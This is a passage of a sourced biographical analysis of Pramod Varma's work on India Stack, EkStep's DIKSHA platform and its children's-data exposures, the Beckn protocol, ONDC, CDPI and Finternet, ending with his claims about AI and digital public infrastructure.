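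Varma claims less credit for India Stack in his article than his biographies give him. He and his co-authors write that it "did not come out of one place" and that several teams built it with "no master directive". They attribute UPI to NPCI's deliberations.

Sanjay Jain and Vivek Raghavan, the other two authors, had worked with Varma on Aadhaar's technical design. Founding Fuel, an Indian business publication, reports that Jain left a prominent job to build Aadhaar. It also credits Sharad Sharma, a former head of Yahoo's Indian research laboratory, with bringing volunteers together. He co-founded iSPIRT, a group of software industry volunteers who helped develop and promote India Stack.

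Varma was almost certainly at the centre of the design work. Jha (2023), in *From Seed to Forest*, a history that the EkStep Foundation helped produce, describes him discussing UPI at the foundation's office in 2014, and launching DigiLocker and eSign with Nilekani while their colleagues concentrated on education. But the UPI design was of little use until NPCI had persuaded banks to connect to it, and NPCI has had to keep the system running ever since. "A leading architect" would therefore be a fairer description of Varma than "the chief architect".

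### EkStep's change of course

Nilekani left UIDAI in 2014 to stand for parliament in Bangalore South, and lost. Soon afterwards he and his wife Rohini, who had worked with education charities for 15 years, visited edX, the online-course provider founded by Harvard and MIT. She asked whether something similar could work for Indian primary schools. They set aside $10 million a year and, in February 2015, founded EkStep with Shankar Maruwada, the Aadhaar veteran who had managed Nilekani's election campaign. Its goal was to improve basic reading and arithmetic for 200 million children within five years.

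Varma was EkStep's chief technology officer from the start until March 2026. He admits that the team knew nothing about education. Their only hypotheses were that people would become more and more connected and that parents would keep spending on their children's schooling. The only engineers EkStep employed were Varma and Madhuchandra R, its head of engineering. It hired about a dozen small companies to write the software.

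EkStep's first products were learning games and tests, followed by an app called Genie. The team celebrated when Genie reached 10,000 children in 2016, then realised that it would never reach 200 million this way. Jha calls the app "a dismal failure". Parents saw digital lessons as secondary to the textbook, so EkStep decided to put the lessons in it.

The new plan was to print a QR code beside a topic in a textbook. A student who scans it with a phone gets a video, an explanation or practice questions on that topic. Teachers could keep their books and their way of teaching, and each state could choose its own material.

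Varma led work on Sunbird, the software behind DIKSHA, from late 2016 or early 2017, while Madhuchandra looked after the older system. Sunbird is a set of open-source parts for jobs such as storing lessons, linking them to QR codes and running courses. A state can replace one part and keep the rest, much as a Yantra customer could connect its own systems through an API. EkStep has since handed Sunbird to an open-source community.

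### DIKSHA: usage and learning

India's education ministry used Sunbird to build DIKSHA, a free platform for schools, and launched it in September 2017. It began mainly as a way to train teachers. NCERT, the national curriculum body that runs DIKSHA, says every state and union territory has adopted it.

In EY's podcast *How technology can improve equitable access to education* (2023), Maruwada said 600 million textbooks carried about ten codes each, linked to more than 300,000 items in over 30 languages. Use grew fastest when schools closed during the pandemic. Madhuchandra says DIKSHA peaked at 25,000 transactions a second, compared with about 1,000 for Aadhaar.

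Maruwada also reported 61 billion minutes of learning. That averages just under four hours over several years for each of India's 260 million school students, and some of the users were teachers. Counts of teachers trained vary too, from about 7 million in Maruwada's account to more than 10 million in Jha's.

None of these figures measures whether children learned more. Shabnam Sinha, a World Bank education specialist, said on the same podcast that the share of Indian ten-year-olds unable to read a simple text had risen from 54% to 57% during the pandemic. She said DIKSHA was one reason the loss was not larger, but she did not compare children who used it with similar children who had not.

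In August 2025 a member of parliament, Baijayant Panda, asked whether anyone had independently assessed DIKSHA's effect on learning. The reply from India's Ministry of Education, *Evaluation of DIKSHA Platform on Learning Outcome* (2025), cited no such study. It reported 5.64 billion completed learning sessions, or at most about 22 per student over eight years, counting every session as a student's. It cited a national survey of 2.1 million students only for data on their access to digital technology.

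Deepika Mogilishetty, EkStep's policy chief, expressed similar doubts. She told Jha that the foundation's work sometimes felt far removed from its mission because basic literacy and numeracy remained unsolved. DIKSHA has given teachers and students a cheap way to find material. EkStep was founded to improve students' reading and arithmetic, and it is still unknown whether DIKSHA has done so.

### Children's data

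In *How Dare They Peep into My Private Life?*, Human Rights Watch (2022) examined 164 educational products that 49 governments had endorsed during the pandemic. DIKSHA was one of eight from India. The report found that the app could collect children's precise location, which its privacy policy did not disclose, and that it sent their data to another company through a tracker designed for advertising. WIRED's *Flaw in Diksha App Exposed the Data of Millions of Indian Students* identifies the company as Google. Many children would have missed lessons if they had not used the app, and some states used quotas to push teachers to get students to download it.

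A more serious failure became public in January 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Indian Government App Exposed Children's Personal Data* (2023) reports that an unprotected server had left the records of nearly 600,000 students and more than a million teachers open to anyone for over a year. The students' records included names, schools, districts and test scores, along with partly hidden phone numbers and email addresses.

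The ministry acknowledged recording DIKSHA users' state and district, but denied collecting their precise locations or using the data for advertising. It did not explain why the app could collect precise locations or why it contained an advertising tracker, according to Human Rights Watch's *Indian Government Moves to Remedy Its Violation of Children’s Privacy* (2023). In February the ministry announced an outside security audit.

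The two partners disagreed about who was responsible. Amarendra Behera, a senior official at the agency that runs DIKSHA, said EkStep was "managing the technical operations". EkStep replied that it had only supported the platform and that the ministry was in charge of security and data policy. The ministry owned DIKSHA and had required many people to use it, so the government was mainly responsible. Still, the server went offline soon after WIRED sent the links to Mogilishetty, which suggests EkStep could at least quickly reach whoever controlled it.

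Varma told Jha that EkStep had decided not to collect "any personal information about anybody", and Maruwada described the usage data as anonymous. That may have been true of EkStep's own work, but the platform that the ministry built with its software held children's names and test scores. UIDAI had built limits on data into Aadhaar's central system, whereas Sunbird was flexible and let its users decide what limits to set.

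## Beckn, CDPI and Networks for Humanity, 2019 to 2026

According to the Computer History Museum, Varma and his colleagues turned in 2018, once India Stack was running, to trade, which in India is fragmented into small markets for transport, farm produce, jobs and shopping. A driver or shopkeeper who wanted customers online usually had to join a platform such as Uber or Amazon, which decided whom to show first and how much commission to take.

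That November Varma and Nilekani called Sujith Nair, who had set up Aadhaar's deduplication system as a consultant at Ernst & Young and now worked for a transport start-up. Nair told Schneider (2025), in *Open Networks*, that he stood at a whiteboard and explained that travel apps were organised by type of vehicle, when a traveller only wants to get from A to B. He thought Nilekani was just curious until Nilekani said, "Let's do it." Nair left his job and gave the idea six months.

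The three founded Beckn in late 2019 with Nilekani as the only investor, according to Entrackr, an Indian start-up news site. The non-profit behind it, first called the Beckn Foundation, is now called FIDE. Varma was still chief architect at UIDAI and chief technology officer at EkStep, so Nair presumably did most of the daily work.

### Why they chose a protocol

Because people can email each other using different companies' software, Nair saw no reason why a passenger and a driver should have to join the same platform. Varma presented the broader case in a May 2022 World Bank talk, *Centralized platforms to decentralized networks, Enabling equitable market access and trust* (2022). A few large companies dominated online travel and commerce, and people had lost control over the data these companies held about them. Another platform, even a public one, would have put its owner in the same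 position.

Beckn began as "a mobility UPI". While writing it, the team noticed that finding, ordering and receiving something works much the same way for a taxi, a meal or a battery charge, so they made the protocol general.

### Booking a ride

Suppose Meera, in Bengaluru, opens a travel app that has no drivers of its own. In the original version of Beckn, which India's commerce network adapted, her app and the drivers' platforms exchange these messages:

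| Meera's app sends | A drivers' platform replies |
|---|---|
| `search`, with her pickup point and destination | `on_search`, with available rides and estimated fares |
| `select`, with the ride she wants | `on_select`, with a quote |
| `init`, with her contact and billing details | `on_init`, with the final terms, including how to pay |
| `confirm`, accepting those terms | `on_confirm`, with the booking |
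| `status` or `track`, while she waits and travels | `on_status` or `on_track`, with the ride's progress or the driver's location |

Each request gets an immediate acknowledgement, and the answer follows in a separate message, which gives a platform time to ask its drivers. Other messages let either side change or cancel the ride, and let Meera rate the driver afterwards. Payment happens outside Beckn, for example through UPI.

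Meera's app sends the `search` to a gateway, which uses the network's registry to find companies with drivers in Bengaluru and forwards the request to each one, so the app doesn't need its own list of companies. The registry lists every approved participant with its role, service area, network address and public key. Participants sign their messages digitally, and receivers check the signatures against these keys. From `select` onwards, Meera's app and the platform she has chosen communicate directly.

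A gateway can see where and when people look for rides but not which ones they take, whereas NPCI handles every UPI payment. An anonymous source was therefore only partly right to tell Entrackr that gateways would hold the kind of data that Uber and its Indian rival Ola have about their customers. Whoever runs the registry has more power than a gateway operator, because they can keep a company out of the network.

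Nair said in October 2025 that four or five people governed the protocol, some of them from FIDE. He was planning a more international structure, but he distrusts large committees and thinks governance should grow with use.

### Namma Yatri

The first Beckn network opened in Kochi, in Kerala, in July 2021. Nair says it didn't grow as much as he had hoped, perhaps because its organisers spent too much effort on governance. Then a group of taxi and autorickshaw drivers in Bengaluru phoned him to ask for the protocol. He assumed they had made a mistake. When they met him, they said they did not know whether Uber was their boss or their partner. They brought screen designs for an app that would let passengers choose from the available drivers, instead of leaving the choice to an algorithm.

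The result was Namma Yatri, whose drivers keep the whole fare and pay a daily software fee of about a quarter to a third of a dollar, however many rides they complete. Nair put the number of drivers at about half a million in 2025.

Most of Nair's half a million drivers can't be using Namma Yatri every day. IndBiz's *ONDC sees 12% rise in transactions in June, driven by retail surge* (2024) reported 3.94 million Namma Yatri rides in June 2024, or about 131,000 a day. ONDC's whole mobility category, which also includes metro tickets and other taxi apps, handled 9.4 million orders in April 2025, according to ThePrint. Even that is fewer than one order a day per driver. Namma Yatri may still have affected drivers who never joined it, since Ola and Uber were trying their own subscription models by 2024.

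### ONDC

The Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC) is India's national network for buying and selling through Beckn. During the pandemic, a task force asked Nair for a platform to get supplies moving. He said he had only a protocol and told them to think of it as UPI for commerce. ONDC's *Our journey* dates the government's advisory council to June 2021 and the non-profit company to December 2021. The first order was for a bunch of coriander in Bengaluru on 29 April 2022.

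A 2026 biography on the Agentic AI Confluence site lists ONDC among the systems Varma helped to architect. FIDE credits Nair with helping to conceive the network, co-writing its strategy paper and recruiting its first participants. Varma's clearest contribution to ONDC is Beckn, the protocol it is built on.

Banks, stock exchanges and other institutions own ONDC. Nair said in October 2025 that ONDC could not take money from Amazon or Uber, but IANS's *Leverage open digital networks to transform retail, distribution ecosystems* (2026) reports that Uber invested in June 2026. ONDC director Adil Zainulbhai called the investment a sign of growing confidence. ONDC now has an investor that competes with Namma Yatri for passengers.

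ONDC handled 218 million transactions in the year to March 2026, or about 18 million a month, according to its *Building Bharat's Digital Commerce Infrastructure*. UPI handled more than 240 billion payments in the same year, over 1,000 times as many, according to Calviño's *ONDC passes 500 million transactions as India's open commerce network scales* (2026). ONDC's running total reached 500 million on 25 July 2026. The government's Press Information Bureau gives a much lower rate of nearly 9 million a month by June, but that can't be a full count, because ONDC was selling more than 375,000 metro and bus tickets a day that month, or over 11 million for the month.

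Public transport has become ONDC's main success. Orissa Diary's *Delhi CM highlights ONDC-enabled metro, bus ticketing* (2026) reports that by September ONDC was handling over 500,000 metro and bus journeys a day through more than 40 apps, about 30% of online public transport transactions. A metro operator that connects once can sell tickets through all of those apps. If each journey counts as one transaction, tickets probably make up more than half of ONDC's volume.

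But ONDC's founders mainly wanted to help small shops compete with Amazon and Flipkart, and it has struggled to do that. *The ONDC puzzle* (Kumar, 2025) reports that retail orders fell from 6.5 million in October 2024 to 4.6 million in February 2025, and ThePrint reports 4.3 million for April. ONDC had cut the maximum incentive for each app from 25 million rupees to 3 million, and the discounts that had attracted shoppers disappeared. PhonePe's shopping app left the network, and Paytm removed the ONDC icon from its own app. Several leaders resigned, including the chief executive, T. Koshi, and the chairman, R. S. Sharma, who had run UIDAI.

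A former ONDC executive told ThePrint that the incentives were only meant to stimulate early demand. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why shoppers left when the discounts ended. Kumar points to a problem in the design. On Amazon, one company handles the catalogue, delivery and refunds. On ONDC, the buyer's app, the seller's app and the courier may be three different companies, and each can blame the others when a parcel goes missing. More than half of users in several surveys found the apps clumsy, and nearly a third complained of poor customer service. A UPI payment needs no stock or returns, and it replaced something people already found inconvenient, whereas shoppers were mostly content with Amazon.

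ONDC replies that it should not try to push everyone into conventional online shopping. Its newer schemes let neighbourhood grocers order stock from many distributors in one place, and let rural producers store goods in post office warehouses. It says one shopping app, HamaraMall, grew 24-fold in a year to more than 200,000 transactions a month. That monthly total equals only about 5% of ONDC's retail orders in April 2025.

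Counts of sellers also vary. The government reports 500,000, while Calviño reports just over 200,000 active retail merchants. Many of the others presumably signed up but have not sold much.

ONDC's next attempt is NearU, which it planned to pilot in Delhi in December 2026. A customer orders a phone from a shared catalogue, the network broadcasts the order to shops within four or five kilometres, and any shop with that phone in stock can deliver it. Business Standard's *ONDC takes on quick commerce with NearU* (2026) gives a delivery target of four hours. Commercial rivals typically deliver within 10 to 20 minutes, but they pay for their own local warehouses, while NearU would use stock that shops already have.

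### Energy and other networks

Beckn's messages can also connect an electric-car driver with charging stations run by different companies, or a household that has spare solar power with a buyer. Nair developed this idea as the Digital Energy Grid with the International Energy Agency, according to India Energy Week's *Sujith Nair*. He told Schneider that the protocol carried "about seventy-five gigawatts of energy transactions". Gigawatts measure the rate at which energy flows, so the figure doesn't show how much electricity anyone has traded. It may refer to the capacity of the connected equipment.

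The Beckn Protocol website also lists networks for health, farming and training in India, and others in the Gambia, Nepal and the Brazilian city of Belém. Nair says most use is still in India.

### The Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure

CDPI advises governments that want to build systems like India's. It is based at IIIT Bangalore, a technology university where Varma is also adjunct faculty. CDPI doesn't charge governments, says it favors no vendor, and works with both proprietary and open-source software. It is backed by the Gates Foundation and Co-Develop, a fund for digital public infrastructure. Their representatives hold three of the four seats on its executive board, and IIIT Bangalore's director holds the fourth. CDPI's staff cover Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, though its team page lists no client governments.

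Varma has co-chaired CDPI since April 2023, now alongside Professor S. Rajagopalan. He does not appear to be a co-founder of CDPI, which gives that title to Kamya Chandra. Varma's 2025 slides, *The Future of DPI*, describe him as co-founder of Networks for Humanity but only as co-chair of CDPI.

His main proposal for other countries is "DPI as a packaged Solution", or DaaS, which he and his co-authors set out in a February 2024 working paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A government would start with a prepared package instead of commissioning each system from scratch. In a Carnegie podcast that May, Varma argued that this would be more efficient and less risky than a custom build.

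The proposal is somewhat at odds with his criticism of ministries that buy finished solutions. A package saves time because somebody else has already made many of the decisions, some of them political, such as whether every agency using an identity system sees the same permanent number.

Banerjee objects that Indian criticism of Aadhaar has had remarkably little influence on how its promoters describe it abroad, even as Indian institutions help other countries adopt similar systems. He is writing about India's exports in general, while CDPI says it follows global safeguards and prefers to upgrade what a country already has. A package could even help by including protections that India added late. UIDAI introduced virtual IDs and separate tokens for each organisation only after issuing more than a billion Aadhaar numbers. A new country could have them from the start, but only if its advisers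 explain why India needed them.

### Networks for Humanity and Finternet

Varma joined his newest organisation, Networks for Humanity (NFH), as co-founder and chief architect in January 2025. It develops Beckn and a financial project called Finternet through labs in the United States, Switzerland, Singapore and India. AVPN's *Networks for Humanity* names Nilekani, Varma, Nair and Siddharth Shetty as its leaders. Deep Tech Week's *Networks for Humanity* instead lists Nilekani as a patron, along with Agustín Carstens, the former head of the Bank for International Settlements.

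Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is funding NFH. Google announced the grant together with an alliance with the World Bank to build AI services for farming, health and training on open networks. The plan is modelled on a pilot in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh that, according to Google Cloud (2025), involved more than 12,800 farmers and helped them increase their profits. Google sells the cloud services and AI models that such networks would use, so an independent evaluation of the pilot would be more convincing.

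Shetty, Finternet's co-creator, had previously led the strategy and design of DEPA, the data-sharing part of India Stack. Carstens and Nilekani set out the idea of Finternet in a 2024 paper for the Bank for International Settlements.

Today a person's savings, shares and land are recorded in separate systems that rarely exchange data. Finternet would represent each asset as a token, a digital entry that records who owns it and the rules for transferring it. Ledgers holding both money and other assets would connect to one another. A farmer with grain in a warehouse could offer its token as security for a loan. The software would lock the token and pay out the loan in one step, so neither side would have to act first and trust the other. When she repaid the loan, the software would unlock the token.

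The technology can't establish who owned the grain before it was tokenized. A token for a field is useful only if the land registry is accurate and a court will enforce the transfer, so each type of asset needs legal work in each country.

In late 2026 Finternet was still mainly a proposal. Deep Tech Week calls it "a vision for a global financial internet", and Linux Foundation's *Featured speakers* also calls it a vision. NFH has labs, money and well-known supporters, but neither profile reports any users or assets.

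### Varma on AI

Varma thinks India's public systems give it an advantage in AI. In the February 2026 keynote that Digital Watch transcribed, he said AI needs services it can operate and trustworthy data. India's identity, signature and payment systems all have APIs, so an AI program can use them. They also produce signed records, such as tax invoices and proof that a lorry passed a toll gate. A lender's software could therefore check a trader's sales without relying on her word. He also expects speech to bring in people who find typing difficult. "If you can do voice-based payment, UPI will go through the roof," he told Analytics India Magazine. In Synapse's *How India is betting big on AI to reinvent its economy* (2025), he said voice could bring 500 million Indians into the "transaction economy".

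In the keynote he also predicted, in what he called a bold prediction, that in ten years countries that combine AI with DPI will have done "10x or 50x better" economically than countries without DPI. He did not say what measure he meant. If he meant growth, and a country without DPI grew by 2% a year, ten times its total growth would require about 12% a year for a decade, and fifty times would require about 28%. No large economy has sustained 28%. As evidence, he cited India's rise from 1,000 start-ups in 2016 to 100,000, with a forecast of a million by 2035, but he did not compare India with a similar country that lacked DPI. He was also wrong to say that only India has billions of digitally signed invoices, since Brazil and Mexico do too. His argument that signed records and APIs make AI more useful is plausible, but it doesn't support a gap of 10 or 50 times.

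### Advisory posts and recognition

The World Bank's 2022 biography lists Varma as an adviser to UIDAI, NPCI, the Goods and Services Tax Network, the National Health Authority and India's securities regulator. He also advised the Turing Institute's identity project in Britain. IIIT Bangalore says he played an important part in designing India's digital health system and Co-WIN, the platform India used to manage Covid vaccinations. In May 2024 the Computer History Museum in California invited him to explain India's systems to an American audience.
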